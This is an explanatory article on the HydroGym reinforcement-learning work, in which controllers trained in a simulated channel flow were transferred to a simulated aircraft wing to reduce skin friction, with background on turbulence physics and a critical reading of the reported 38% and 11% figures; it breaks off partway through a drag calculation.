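# AI agents that cut friction on a simulated aircraft wing by 38%

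## What the researchers reported in August 2026

Active flow control is a branch of engineering that changes how a fluid moves by adding energy to it, for instance by driving small jets of air through the skin of a wing. In August 2026, a team led from the University of Washington, the University of Michigan, RWTH Aachen University and the Technical University of Munich reported in *Nature* that it had trained small neural networks to control such jets. The networks learned by trial and error in a simple simulated flow between two flat walls. The team then used them, unchanged, on a simulated aircraft wing, where they reduced the friction between the air and the surface. *The HydroGym reinforcement learning platform for fluid dynamics* (2026) mostly describes HydroGym, an open platform with more than 60 simulated flows on which researchers can train and compare controllers. The wing test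 is one of several demonstrations in the paper and the one that drew press coverage.

The jets cut friction by 38% over the part of the wing where they worked, and the total drag of the wing section fell by 11%. Searching for a good controller in the flat channel took about 10,000 times less computing than the team estimates it would have taken on the wing itself. Lagemann, Mokbel and colleagues (2025), in *The HydroGym Reinforcement Learning Platform for Fluid Dynamics*, the preprint of the Nature paper, give the 38% and the computing figure in their abstract and put the 11% in a figure caption, although the 11% comes closest to what would matter on an aircraft. Michigan Engineering's *HydroGym trains, assesses AI for actively controlling fluid dynamics* announced a cut of 38% "across the wing", but the preprint limits it to the controlled region, a stretch of one surface from 25% to 86%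 of the way back from the front edge.

The figures come from a numerical simulation of the air around a short slice of straight wing with a standard symmetrical profile, the NACA 0012, not from a physical model in a wind tunnel. The wing's shape stayed fixed throughout, and only the air passing through its surface changed. Infobae's *La inteligencia artificial encuentra una vía para diseñar alas de avión* (2026), which relayed a report from New Scientist, nevertheless had a headline about designing more efficient wings.

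### Drag, boundary layers and the Reynolds number

Air holds back a moving body in two ways. Pressure drag comes from pressure differences between the front and rear of the body, and friction drag, also called skin-friction drag, comes from air rubbing along its surface. Turning a thin plate from face-on to edge-on in the wind changes its drag from almost all pressure drag to almost all friction drag. A wing has both kinds, and the HydroGym controllers reduced the friction drag.

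The air in direct contact with a wing does not slide over it. It sticks, so its speed relative to the surface is zero, and a short distance further out it moves at the full speed of the outer flow. The thin layer in which the speed makes this climb is the boundary layer. How hard the air pulls on each square metre of surface depends on how steep the climb is right at the wall:

τ_w = μ (du/dy), taken at y = 0

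Here τ_w is the wall shear stress, u is the speed along the surface, y is the distance from it, and μ is the viscosity, the fluid's resistance to flow (much higher for honey than for water). Reducing friction drag means making u increase more gradually with y at the surface.

In a laminar boundary layer, air moves in smooth sheets that slide past one another. In a turbulent one, eddies of many sizes bring fast air down to the surface and carry slow air away, so the air's speed rises more steeply at the surface and friction increases. Turbulence also makes these flows harder to compute. As researchers explain in the University of Chicago's *Scientists pair AI and human knowledge to tackle notoriously difficult physics question*, large and small eddies affect each other, and no simple equation describes the whole, so a computer has to work through every small interaction. HydroGym's turbulent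 flows require all of this computation because the team resolves the eddies directly instead of replacing them with an approximate model.

Whether a flow is laminar or turbulent depends largely on its Reynolds number, a ratio of inertia to viscosity:

Re = U L / ν

U is a typical speed, L a typical length, and ν the viscosity divided by the density. At low Reynolds numbers, viscosity damps disturbances before they can grow, while at high ones they grow into eddies. For a wing, the length is usually the chord, the distance from front edge to rear edge, and the symbol is Re_c. The simulated wing had an Re_c of 200,000, about that of a model aircraft wing with a 20-centimetre chord in air moving at 15 metres per second. Lagemann and colleagues put many industrial flows at 10 million to 100 million.

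The controllers trained in a channel with a Reynolds number of 206, compared with 200,000 for the wing, but this thousandfold difference is partly an effect of definition. Engineers calculate the channel figure, Re_τ, from half the channel's height and the friction velocity, u_τ = √(τ_w/ρ), where ρ is the fluid's density. The friction velocity expresses wall friction as a speed, and it is only a small fraction of the main flow's speed. Because the two Reynolds numbers are based on different quantities, their ratio does not measure how much harder the wing is.

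### Passive and active control

Aircraft designers have mostly dealt with drag by shaping the vehicle. Shaping is a passive method, meaning that it needs no power once the part is built. SciTechDaily's *Tiny Hidden Vibrations Could Make Aircraft More Fuel Efficient* covers another passive method, which leaves the outer shape unchanged. Mahmoud Hussein, an engineer at the University of Colorado Boulder, places specially structured materials beneath a surface so that their microscopic vibrations interact with the passing air.

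Active methods, such as moving flaps, spinning parts and blowing jets, can respond to the flow as it changes, but they need power while they run. That power must be subtracted from whatever the lower drag saves. The 11% drag reduction does not account for the power used to run the jets, so it should not be read as a fuel saving. Lagemann and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that active drag reduction could cut aviation fuel use by up to 15%, but that estimate is for the field as a whole, not their wing.

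The agents could act on the HydroGym wing only by blowing air out through its surface or sucking it in. Michigan Engineering compared the walls of the training channel to air hockey tables, which are covered in holes. The team also required zero net mass flux, meaning that blowing and suction had to balance over the controlled area at every moment. Without that rule, a controller could lower friction just by blowing air out everywhere, which thickens the slow layer at the wall.

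### How reinforcement learning produces a controller

The controllers learned when to blow and when to suck through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error towards a numerical reward. In Caltech's *improving aircraft design with machine learning and a more efficient model*, Bae, a researcher who applies the method to turbulent flow, compares the reward to the treat a dog gets for doing what its owner wants. Supervised learning, the other common approach, needs examples labelled with the right answers. No such examples exist for a jet in a turbulent boundary layer, because nobody knows the right answer in advance.

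At each step, the controller receives a description of the situation, called the state, and outputs an action. The simulation advances the flow under that action and returns a reward and the next state, and the loop repeats. The rule that links states to actions is called the policy, and here it is a neural network. Training adjusts the network to maximize the total reward over time rather than each reward separately, because a puff of air may lower friction only some moments later and further downstream. The team trained the wing controllers with an algorithm called TD3, which handles this delay by training additional networks to estimate how much reward will eventually follow from an action, then shifting the policy towards actions with higher estimates.

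Lagemann and colleagues define each of these elements for the wing controllers:

| Element | In the wing work |
|---|---|
| State | Fluctuations in two air velocities, one along the surface and one perpendicular to it, at a set small height above it |
| Action | The speed of blowing or suction, never more than the friction velocity u_τ in either direction |
| Reward | r = 1 − τ_w(controlled) / τ_w(uncontrolled) |
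| Policy | A neural network trained in the channel |

The reward, r, is the fraction by which the jets reduce the wall shear stress. It is 0 if they make no difference, 0.38 if they cut the stress by 38%, and negative if they increase it. The reward has no term for the shape of the wing or the kind of eddy to target.

Learning this way usually takes thousands or millions of interactions, and in this field each one requires running more of a flow simulation that takes a lot of computing. Steven Brunton of the University of Washington, who leads the HydroGym project, told New Scientist that even with the world's fastest computers, engineers may be a century away from simulating the flows they really care about at full scale, Infobae reported. The researchers therefore trained the agents on a surrogate, the flow in a flat channel, which takes less computing to simulate. They then used the agents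 on the wing with no further training, which machine-learning researchers call zero-shot transfer.

Ricardo Vinuesa of the University of Michigan, one of the paper's senior authors, argued in the same coverage that the AI had not merely memorised one flow configuration. The wing result supports this, since a controller that worked only in the channel would have failed on the wing. The preprint's abstract includes the broader claim that the findings suggest such controllers can uncover "essential physics". One wing profile, tested at one angle and one Reynolds number, is thin evidence for a claim that broad.

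### What "AI agents" means here

Press reports credited the result to "AI agents", but not the kind most readers in 2026 will think of, which are language models that plan, write code and look things up. OpenAI used agents of that kind on the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* reported that as many as 10,000 of them worked together, and Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* described how they brainstormed ideas, ran code and drew on stored online information. Aerospace engineers use the term too. RPI (2026) announced in February that the engineer Shaowu Pan and a group of students had built "agentic AI" into the software that computes airflow, to speed up aircraft design.

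A HydroGym agent is one copy of the controller, acting at one place on the surface. It takes in air velocities from its own patch and sets a jet speed. It has no language or plan, and no access to anything beyond that patch. Reinforcement learning researchers used the word "agent" in this sense long before chatbots existed. A single network controlling the whole wing would have to take in far too much information at once. Because the flow follows the same rules at every point of the surface, many copies of one small network can each handle a local patch instead. The copies share what they learn during training, and the balance rule ties their jets together.

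The two kinds of agent are easier to confuse because both involve the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as air and water move. OpenAI's agents proved a theorem about those equations, and Mint reported that the proof also exists in a version verified with Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments. HydroGym's agents push on a simulated fluid, whose motion a computer calculates from those equations. Lagemann and colleagues also draw a comparison with large language models. They hope for a future "foundation model for flow control", trained on many different flows as a language model is trained on many texts, but the controllers on the wing had trained on a single channel flow.

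### From a conference talk to Nature

The project predates the news coverage. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the HydroGym code repository to 29 December 2021. On 19 November 2023, Ludger Paehler of the Technical University of Munich presented *HydroGym* (Paehler, Callaham and colleagues, 2023) in a 13-minute talk at a meeting of the American Physical Society. The work, by five people from Munich and Washington, introduced a "control framework" for fluid dynamics. Vinuesa, then at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, chaired the session but was not yet an author.

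*HydroGym* (2025), a conference paper, followed at the annual Learning for Dynamics and Control meeting (L4DC) in Ann Arbor, Michigan, on 4 to 6 June 2025. In it, Lagemann, Paehler and colleagues, a group of nine, argued that reinforcement learning had progressed slowly in flow control because it lacked standard platforms. This argument has remained central to the project. On 19 December 2025, Lagemann, Mokbel and colleagues (2025), by then a group of fifteen, released the first version of the longer preprint, also titled *HydroGym*, which presented 42 simulated flows.

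The 2026 revision added the wing and raised the number of flows to 61 and the number of authors to 21. Vinuesa and Yuning Wang, both at Michigan, were among the six new authors. In 2025, they and Marco Atzori had published a study that applied opposition control, a hand-written rule for blowing and suction, to simulated wing sections, and the wing test may have come from that work. Nature published the HydroGym paper on or about 19 August 2026. The University of Michigan's *HydroGym Trains, Assesses AI for Actively Controlling Fluid Dynamics* (2026) reported the news to alumni on 26 August, and Infobae carried the New Scientist story for Spanish-speaking readers on 30 August.

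Christian Lagemann, the first author, was a postdoctoral researcher under Brunton in Washington and has since moved to Aachen. Vinuesa, Wolfgang Schröder of Aachen and Nikolaus Adams of Munich led the project with Brunton. Other authors work in South Korea, Sweden, France and Britain, and at a German research centre for neurodegenerative diseases.

Most of the money came from the US National Science Foundation and from Boeing, which has a commercial interest in wings with less drag. Brunton's professorship at Washington is also named after Boeing. The US Army Research Office, the German Research Foundation, the European Research Council and the University of Michigan also contributed money, and Germany's Gauss Centre for Supercomputing provided computing time. One of the European grants, Vinuesa's DEEPCONTROL, has aims similar to those of the wing test. According to *Innovative Strömungssteuerungsstrategien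 für reduzierte Emissionen*, its entry in the European Union's CORDIS database of research projects, DEEPCONTROL is meant to use detailed simulations and reinforcement learning to predict and control the flow around wings in real time from sparse measurements.

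## Theory: where turbulent friction comes from and why a flat channel can stand in for a wing

Training in a flat channel can prepare a controller for a wing only if the air just above the wing moves in much the same way as the fluid just above a flat wall. The two flows differ through most of the boundary layer, but very close to the surface, turbulence forms the same pattern in channels, over flat plates and on wings. This pattern accounts for much of the friction that turbulence adds.

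### How turbulence near a wall keeps itself going

In *The structure of turbulent boundary layers* (1967), Kline, Reynolds and colleagues made the flow nearest the wall visible and found organised motion there. Engineers had called this region the "laminar sublayer" because they assumed the fluid in it moved smoothly. Long, narrow strips of slow fluid, now called streaks, lay along the flow with faster fluid between them. A streak would drift away from the wall, begin to oscillate and then burst, throwing its fluid into the faster flow above. Kline and colleagues thought this sequence played a dominant role in producing new turbulence.

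It took much longer to explain how new streaks replaced the ones that had burst. In ordinary turbulence the eddies lie scattered at random, and no two are identical. Hamilton, Kim and Waleffe (1995), in *Regeneration mechanisms of near-wall turbulence structures*, got around this by simulating almost the smallest patch of turbulence that could survive. They took the flow between two parallel walls sliding in opposite directions, lowered its Reynolds number and then shrank the simulated box. Turbulence lasted at a Reynolds number of 400 and died at 300. The small box had room for only one set of streaks and vortices, which went through the same cycle again and again:

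1. Vortices make streaks. A vortex whose axis lies along the flow lifts slow fluid away from the wall on one side and pushes fast fluid towards the wall on the other. This leaves a slow streak next to a fast one.
2. The streaks break down. They start out nearly straight, become wavy and then dissolve into smaller eddies.
3. The breakdown renews the vortices. The wavy motions interact and add rotation in the places where the old vortices already are, and the strengthened vortices make the next streaks.

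Hamilton and colleagues tested each link in the cycle by deleting parts of the simulated flow. With the streaks removed and the vortices held in place, new streaks grew about as fast as in the full simulation. Wavy disturbances grew with the streaks alone but not with the vortices alone, so the instability comes from the streaks. When the researchers kept only the average flow and the wavy motions, vortices reappeared and the whole cycle restarted. The cycle is not perfectly regular. In a few rounds the vortices were hardly renewed, but the turbulence survived.

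A flow that barely stays turbulent might not represent ordinary turbulence. In *The autonomous cycle of near-wall turbulence*, Jiménez and Pinelli (1999) altered simulations of channel flow at moderate Reynolds numbers to tell several possible cycles apart. They found a cycle near the wall that does not depend on the outer flow. It has the same links, with vortices forming streaks and unstable streaks forming vortices. Interrupting either process made the flow laminar. A simulation of little more than the near-wall region can therefore reproduce the cycle, and jets that disrupt one stage should also weaken the stages that follow.

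### Why the cycle raises friction

The vortices replace slow fluid near the wall with faster fluid, which makes the flow speed rise more steeply at the wall. Hamilton and colleagues checked this by starting from the straight-line speed profile of a laminar flow and adding only the vortices. The profile soon became very similar to that of the full turbulent simulation.

By their figures, the friction Reynolds number, Re_τ, varied between 31.5 and 37.7 over the cycle. In a laminar flow between the same walls, it would be 20, the square root of 400. Friction is proportional to the square of Re_τ here, so the turbulent friction was between 2.5 and 3.6 times the laminar value.

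For a boundary layer, a formula isolates the part of the friction that comes from turbulent mixing. Wang, Atzori and Vinuesa (2024), in *Opposition control applied to turbulent wings*, the preprint of their 2025 wing study, write it as:

c_T = −4 ∫ (1 − η) (⟨u′v′⟩ / U_e²) dη, from η = 0 to η = 1

Here c_T is a contribution to the friction coefficient, c_f = τ_w / (½ρU_e²), and U_e is the speed at the outer edge of the layer. The height η runs from 0 at the wall to 1 at that edge. The departures from the average speed along the surface and perpendicular to it are u′ and v′, and the angle brackets mark an average. Slow fluid moving up has a negative u′ and a positive v′, while fast fluid moving down has the opposite signs. The product u′v′ is negative in both cases, so both motions increase friction. The factor (1 − η) gives the product the most weight near the wall.

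### Wall units

The streaks on a small wing are a millimetre or two apart, and in a slow water channel they can be nearly a centimetre apart. Researchers compare such flows by measuring each one against its own friction and viscosity. The friction velocity, u_τ, gives a natural unit of length, ν/u_τ, and a natural unit of time, ν/u_τ². Heights and times in these wall units carry a plus sign:

y⁺ = y u_τ / ν and t⁺ = t u_τ² / ν

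In wall units, neighbouring slow streaks are about 100 apart in a wide range of flows. This spacing has the form of a Reynolds number, a speed times a length divided by viscosity. Below about 100, the cycle cannot sustain itself. When Hamilton and colleagues narrowed their box further, the turbulence died along with the streaks. They also cite their earlier work, in which they converted the value of 100 to the usual Reynolds numbers and correctly predicted where turbulence becomes possible in several other flows.

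*Physics-guided surrogate learning enables zero-shot control of turbulent wings* (Wang, Suárez and colleagues, 2026), the follow-up to the HydroGym wing test, compared a simulated wing with simulated channels in these units. Both flows were dimensionless, so the table below illustrates them with realistic sizes. The wing has a 20-centimetre chord and flies at 15 metres per second. The channel holds water 2 centimetres deep.

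| | Wing, 40% of the way back | Water channel |
|---|---|---|
| Main flow speed | 15 m/s | 0.23 m/s |
| Friction velocity | 0.95 m/s | 0.014 m/s |
| One wall unit of length | 0.016 mm | 0.071 mm |
| Height where the speed along the surface fluctuates most | about 0.2 mm | about 0.9 mm |
| The same height in wall units | 12–14 | 12–14 |
| Sideways spacing of the strongest streaks | about 1.4 mm | about 8 mm |
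| The same spacing in wall units | 85–97 | 98–125 |

In millimetres, the turbulence in the channels is four to six times larger than on the wing. In wall units, the fluctuations peak at the same height and the streak spacings are close. The peak average squared fluctuation, divided by u_τ², is also similar, at 7.6 to 8.2 on the wing and 7.1 to 7.2 in the channels.

Wall units also allow a fairer comparison between the HydroGym wing and its training channel, which had an Re_τ of 206. A boundary layer has its own Re_τ, based on its thickness. For the NACA 0012 wing at Re_c = 200,000, the 2024 figures from Wang and colleagues imply an Re_τ of about 89 at 40% of the way back and about 205 at 75%.

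### Opposition control

If friction comes from slow fluid rising and fast fluid sinking, blowing and suction can reduce it by working against both. Choi, Moin and Kim proposed a rule of this kind in 1994, now known as opposition control. It measures the vertical speed v at a small height y_s above the surface and applies the opposite speed at the wall:

v_wall = −α [v(y_s) − ⟨v(y_s)⟩]

The factor α sets the strength of the blowing and suction and is usually 1. Subtracting the average, ⟨v(y_s)⟩, keeps the two in balance. The wall sucks fluid back where it is rising at the measuring height and blows against it where it is sinking.

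With α = 1, the vertical speed at the wall is equal and opposite to the speed at y_s. It must pass through zero near the midpoint, so little fluid crosses that level, which researchers call a virtual wall. The virtual wall keeps the vortices' mixing away from the real surface, where that mixing would otherwise steepen the speed profile.

The usual measuring height is 15 wall units. Wang and colleagues found in 2026 that opposition control in a channel with an Re_τ of 206 cut friction by 10.8% when it measured at 5 wall units and by 25.0% at 15. At 25 wall units, it increased friction by 38.6%. Measuring too far from the wall makes the control unstable, as Hammond and colleagues reported in 1998.

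Choi, Moin and Kim cut friction by 22.96% in their simulated channel, according to the 2024 study by Wang and colleagues, who got 22.46% with a similar set-up and their own code. The rule cannot improve with experience, and it uses only the vertical speed. The HydroGym agents also receive the speed along the surface, in which the streaks are most visible.

### Measuring a boundary layer that changes

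Far from a channel's entrance, the average flow is the same all along its length, while a boundary layer thickens and changes shape toward the back of a wing. Engineers describe the state of the boundary layer with a few standard quantities. The two integrals below run from the wall to the edge of the layer, and U is the average speed at height y.

- Displacement thickness, δ* = ∫ (1 − U/U_e) dy, is the distance by which the slow layer pushes the outer flow away from the surface.
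- Momentum thickness, θ = ∫ (U/U_e)(1 − U/U_e) dy, expresses the momentum that the layer has lost as a thickness of full-speed flow. It also gives a Reynolds number, Re_θ = U_e θ/ν.
- Shape factor, H = δ*/θ, is about 2.6 for a laminar layer on a flat plate and usually between 1.2 and 1.6 for a turbulent one. Rising pressure increases it.
- The Clauser pressure-gradient parameter, β = (δ*/τ_w)(dP/dx), compares the force from the change in pressure P along the surface with the force of friction.

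The air over the rear of a wing slows down, and its pressure rises. This adverse pressure gradient, where β is positive, pushes back on the slow air near the surface and can eventually make the flow separate. In the 2026 study, values of β up to 1 count as mild and values of 5 or more as strong. Three-quarters of the way back along the wing, β was 0.45 on the symmetrical NACA 0012 at zero angle of attack and 3.4 on the cambered NACA 4412 at 5 degrees.

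### Opposition control and steady blowing on simulated wings

Wang and colleagues (2024) tested opposition control on both wings at Re_c = 200,000, over the same stretch of the upper surface as in the HydroGym test. For comparison, they tried uniform blowing, a steady flow of air out through the surface at 0.1% of the flight speed. The changes below are for the whole wing section.

| Wing and control | Friction drag | Pressure drag | Total drag |
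|---|---|---|---|
| NACA 0012, opposition control | −7.6% | 0.0% | −6.8% |
| NACA 0012, uniform blowing | −3.8% | +21.4% | 0.0% |
| NACA 4412, opposition control | −5.5% | −4.6% | −5.1% |
| NACA 4412, uniform blowing | −4.7% | +13.8% | +2.8% |

Uniform blowing acts much like a stronger adverse pressure gradient. It thickens the boundary layer, which raises pressure drag. This increase cancelled the reduction in friction drag on one wing and exceeded it on the other. Uniform suction has the opposite effect, raising friction and weakening the turbulent fluctuations. In earlier simulations of the NACA 4412, various combinations of blowing and suction reduced friction drag by at most 8% and total drag by at most 5%.

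Opposition control cut friction locally by much more than these totals. On the NACA 0012, the cut reached about 40% at mid-chord and then stayed near 20%. On the NACA 4412, it peaked at about 30% and shrank towards the rear as the pressure gradient grew. The controlled stretch covers about 30% of the wing's surface, counting both sides, so an average cut of about a quarter there lowers the friction of the whole section by 7.6%.

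Cutting friction by a large percentage at one point on a wing also doesn't guarantee lower total drag. At 75% of the chord on the NACA 4412, uniform blowing cut friction by 27% and opposition control cut it by 19%, yet blowing raised the wing's total drag. The adverse pressure gradient had already slowed the air near the surface there, leaving little friction to remove.

The exact totals are somewhat uncertain. For the same control on the NACA 4412, Wang and colleagues reported in 2026 that total drag fell by 3.8% instead of 5.1%, with no change in pressure drag. They averaged the flow over a longer time, which may explain part of the difference. The 40% peak on the NACA 0012 may not be typical of turbulent flow, because the boundary layer at 40% of the chord had probably not become fully turbulent. The published thicknesses there give a shape factor of about 2, which is between the laminar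 and turbulent ranges.

### The argument for a surrogate channel

Lagemann and colleagues use the term "specificity trap" for the problem that each flow controller suits only one shape and one operating condition. If the cycle of streaks and vortices near the wall runs independently of the outer flow and has the same size in wall units everywhere, a controller that acts only on that cycle should not depend on the shape of the surface. The HydroGym agents fit this description fairly well because they sense and act only close to the surface.

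Opposition control is the best precedent for moving a controller from a channel to a wing, because it amounts to a zero-shot transfer without any learning. Choi, Moin and Kim devised it for a channel, and it later lowered friction on two wings. Of the measuring heights tested on a wing in the 2024 study, from 7.5 to 17.5 wall units, those between 12.5 and 15 worked best, so the value from the channel still worked.

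Opposition control also cuts friction by similar amounts in channels, on flat plates and on wings. The reduction is about 22% to 25% in channels. Stroh and colleagues found about 20% in 2015 for a boundary layer on a flat plate without a pressure gradient, and the reductions on the two wings were 22% and 19% at 75% of the chord. The virtual wall also forms at nearly the same height, at 7.5 wall units in a channel, 8 on a flat plate and about 7 on the wings.

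Control changes the channel and wing flows in a similar way. In the 2026 simulations, opposition control raised the height of the strongest fluctuations from about 14 wall units to 19–20 in the channels, and from 12–13 to 18–19 on the wing.

This evidence makes the surrogate plausible for opposition control, a rule with one input and a fixed response. A trained network could still learn responses that work only in the channel. For it to work on the wing, the speeds it measures must relate to friction there as they do in the channel, and the match is only partial. Without control, at about 65% of the chord, the speed measured about 15 wall units from the wall had a correlation of 0.58 with friction fluctuations on the wing, compared with 0.69 in the matching channel. In both flows, the speed signal came slightly before the friction signal, by 6 to 8 wall units of time.

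### Where the channel and the wing differ

The wing's curvature is its most obvious difference from a flat channel, but probably the one that matters least here. Over the controlled stretch of the NACA 0012, the radius of curvature is roughly 300 times the boundary layer's thickness, so the surface is almost flat on the scale of the eddies.

The boundary layer's growth along the wing matters more. A simulated channel is periodic, so fluid leaving at one end re-enters at the other, and the average flow is the same all along the wall. On a wing, jets near the front alter the layer that reaches the jets behind them. Control also affects the flow beyond the controlled area. On both wings, friction just downstream of opposition control rose above its uncontrolled value. Boundary layers also have stronger fluctuations in pressure and in vertical and sideways velocity than channels do. Stroh and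 colleagues compared the two and found that results also depend on where the controlled region lies.

In a boundary layer, the friction formula given earlier has extra terms for the pressure gradient and for the way the flow changes downstream, and these terms show how much the differences from a channel matter. At 75% of the chord on the NACA 0012, turbulent mixing supplied 82% of the friction, and the extra terms almost cancelled each other. On the NACA 4412, mixing alone would have produced 180% of the actual friction, and the extra terms removed about 100 percentage points. By this measure, the NACA 0012 used in the HydroGym test resembles a channel far more than the NACA 4412 does.

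Even on the NACA 0012, weaker mixing accounted for only about half of the 22% friction cut from opposition control. Most of the rest came through the terms for pressure and downstream change, which a channel cannot reproduce. Wang and colleagues warned in 2024 that these terms are hard to interpret because they are large and partly cancel, so the split is a rough guide.

The adverse pressure gradient causes the most trouble. It strengthens the average flow away from the wall, which carries small eddies outwards and feeds larger motions in the outer part of the layer. At about 65% of the chord on the NACA 4412, the squared vertical and sideways velocity fluctuations, in wall units, reached about twice their values in the matching channel. Opposition control acts close to the surface and has little effect on these outer motions, and measuring the flow further out makes the control unstable.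 The outer motions also matter more at the Reynolds numbers of real aircraft.

This problem remains even though Jiménez and Pinelli found that the near-wall cycle can survive without the outer flow, because the outer flow still affects the cycle when present. Marusic, Mathis and Hutchins proposed in 2010 that fluctuations near a wall consist of a universal small-scale signal that larger outer motions strengthen or weaken. A controller trained in a channel can learn the universal part, but the outer motions there differ from those on a wing.

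Wang and colleagues (2026) found a limit to the approach on the NACA 4412. They divided the controlled surface into four blocks and looked for a channel with the same Re_θ as each. For the first three blocks, where β averaged 0.39, 0.73 and 1.42, they found channels that matched to within 2%. In the last block, β averaged 5.27 and the flow was close to separating. Channel flow stays attached to the walls, so no channel could reproduce those conditions, and the team could not train a controller for that block until they had changed the flow with steady suction.

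## The wing simulation and what the 38% measures

The HydroGym test used a wing with a much weaker adverse pressure gradient than the one that prevented channel training at the rear of the NACA 4412. β rises only from 0.35 at 40% of the chord to 0.45 at 75% over the upper surface of the NACA 0012. This wing is also symmetrical and was set at zero angle to the oncoming air, so the test measured drag on a wing that produced no lift.

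### The simulated wing

Lagemann and colleagues simulated a region of air six chords long and four chords high around a slice of wing one-tenth of a chord wide. The slice is wide enough for about ten slow streaks side by side. Air that leaves through one side of the slice re-enters through the other, so the wing has no tips. A separate, simpler simulation of a much larger area supplied the air speeds at the edges of the region.

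Without intervention, the air might stay laminar over much of a wing this small and slow, so the team applied a small fluctuating force at 10% of the chord on both sides. This imitates the devices that experimenters attach to wind-tunnel models. The force creates strong streaks that break down into turbulence. The jets operated on one side only, from 25% to 86% of the chord, so the turbulence had some distance to develop before it reached them.

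Lagemann and colleagues give two different sizes for the wing's computing grid: 219,456,000 points in a table of all the environments and about 110 million in the supplement. The smaller number fits the wing they describe, which has 220,000 blocks of 8 × 8 × 8 points, or 112.6 million points. The larger number is exactly 127,000 × 12 × 12 × 12, which matches the grid Wang and colleagues used for the NACA 4412 in 2024, so the table almost certainly lists the grid for the wrong wing.

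Lagemann and colleagues also describe the type of simulation inconsistently. In their discussion of limitations, they write that every HydroGym flow comes from direct numerical simulation, which computes even the smallest eddies, but in the supplement they describe the wing run as a high-resolution large-eddy simulation. This method computes all but the smallest eddies and adds a damping term to remove the energy those eddies would have absorbed. The supplement is more reliable because it describes the method in detail, and because Wang and colleagues used the same method and software for the same wing.

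The grid points on the wing's surface are up to 18 wall units apart along the flow and 9 across it, roughly one and a half to two times coarser than the spacings of 12 and 4 that the HydroGym team calls "DNS-like" for a flat plate. The choice of simulation method probably matters little for a wing without jets. An earlier comparison on the NACA 4412, at an Re_c of 400,000, found excellent agreement between the two methods for the average speed and the turbulent mixing. But that comparison had no blowing or suction, and jets change the flow very close to the wall, where the eddies are smallest. A direct numerical simulation of the controlled wing would therefore be a useful check on the 38%.

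### How the controller moved from the channel to the wing

The agents trained on a single channel, which the team chose to match the average Re_θ (the Reynolds number based on momentum thickness) over the controlled stretch of the wing. The channel had an Re_θ of 365 and the wing averaged 382, a difference of 4.5%. But Re_θ on the wing grows from 275 at 40% of the chord to 527 at 75%, so the boundary layer was thinner than in training near the front of the stretch and thicker near the rear.

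In their main text, Lagemann and colleagues emphasise the "radical difference in geometry, pressure gradients, and Reynolds number" between the channel and the wing. According to the supplement, they also worked to make the two flows similar near the wall. They matched Re_θ and gave the channel's grid nearly the same spacing in wall units as the wing's, so that each jet would cover a similar area relative to the streaks. The match is only partial, so the transfer is still a real test. But it shows only that a controller can move between flows that engineers have deliberately matched, not between any two flows.

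A network that had learned in the channel's wall units also needed the wing's measurements in wall units. The friction velocity u_τ changes along the chord, so the team rescaled the following quantities with it:

- The agents' inputs, the two velocity fluctuations, came from a height of y = 15ν/u_τ above the surface, and the team scaled them by the local friction velocity.
- The speed of blowing or suction could not exceed the local u_τ.
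- The agents chose a new jet speed every Δt = 0.6ν/⟨u_τ⟩², where ⟨u_τ⟩ is the average friction velocity over the controlled stretch.

On a wing with a 20-centimetre chord flying at 15 metres per second, the measuring height would be about 0.33 millimetres at 40% of the chord and 0.30 millimetres at 75%. The jets could reach about 0.7 metres per second, or 5% of the flight speed, and would change speed nearly 60,000 times a second.

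The update interval could not follow the local friction exactly, because all the agents had to act at the same moments. Measured in local wall units, the interval was about 22% longer at 75% of the chord than at 40%. On the wing, blowing and suction had to balance across the span at each distance from the front edge, rather than over the whole wall as in the channel, so the agents could not blow steadily near the front and compensate with suction near the rear.

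"Zero-shot" here means that the agents were not trained on the wing, but the method still needed data from it. The rescaling used a curve of u_τ along the chord from an earlier simulation of the same wing without control. The team also needed the wing's average Re_θ to choose the channel. On an aircraft, friction changes with speed and angle, so a controller would need either a stored table of values or a way to measure friction in flight.

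It is also unclear how much the team used the wing to select a controller. Lagemann and colleagues consider a procedure with "periodic validation on the full wing geometry", meaning occasional checks on the wing during the search, when they estimate how much computing the work requires. If such checks influenced which network the team kept, the published result would partly reflect that selection. They describe the reported test as a direct transfer with no fine-tuning.

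### The agents compared with simpler controllers

The controlled run started from a fully turbulent flow around the uncontrolled wing. For this wing, the averages settle after about 20 flow-over times. A flow-over time is how long air at the flight speed takes to travel one chord. With a 20-centimetre chord and a speed of 15 metres per second, 20 flow-over times are just over a quarter of a second of flight.

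Lagemann and colleagues report that the agents cut friction by 38% and total drag by 11%. They also report that the agents did substantially better than opposition control and uniform blowing, but they give no numbers for those two methods. Those numbers come from the 2024 study by Wang and colleagues, which Lagemann's team cites for the comparison. The table below lists them as drag coefficients, meaning each force divided by a standard force based on the flight speed and the wing's area.

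| NACA 0012, whole wing section | Friction drag | Pressure drag | Total drag | Change in total drag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.0105 | 0.0014 | 0.0118 | |
| Uniform blowing | 0.0101 | 0.0017 | 0.0118 | 0.0% |
| Opposition control | 0.0097 | 0.0014 | 0.0110 | −6.8% |
| HydroGym agents | | | about 0.0105 | −11% |

The agents' coefficient is calculated from the 11% and the uncontrolled total. On this wing, the agents reduced drag by about 1.6 times as much as opposition control, the better of the two simpler methods.

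The local figures are harder to compare because the effect of each method varies along the wing. Uniform blowing cut friction by about 20% at 30% of the chord, by only 2% at mid-chord and by about 14% at 75%. Opposition control had a 40% peak at mid-chord and a spike of about 38% at the edge of the controlled region, where the switch from jets to solid wall causes strong pressure fluctuations.

Opposition control had already achieved a 38% cut at a single point on this wing, so the agents' figure is an advance only if it describes the whole controlled stretch. Lagemann and colleagues call the figure "local" in the main text, which could mean either. The 11% makes it possible to work out which meaning fits.

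### Why a 38% cut in friction lowers total drag by 11%

If pressure drag stays the same, the fall in total drag depends on two quantities:

fall in total drag = s × r

Here r is the average friction cut in the controlled region, and s is the share of the wing's total drag that comes from friction in that region. Total drag fell by 11%, so with r = 0.38, s must be 0.11/0.38, or about 29%.

The published coefficients give an independent estimate of s:

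1. Friction makes up 0.0105 of the total 0.0118, or 89%.
2. The wing is symmetrical and at zero angle, so each side contributes half of the friction, or 44.5% of total drag.
3. The controlled stretch covers 61% of the chord on one side. If friction were the same everywhere on that side, the stretch would account for 61% of 44.5%, or about 27% of total drag.

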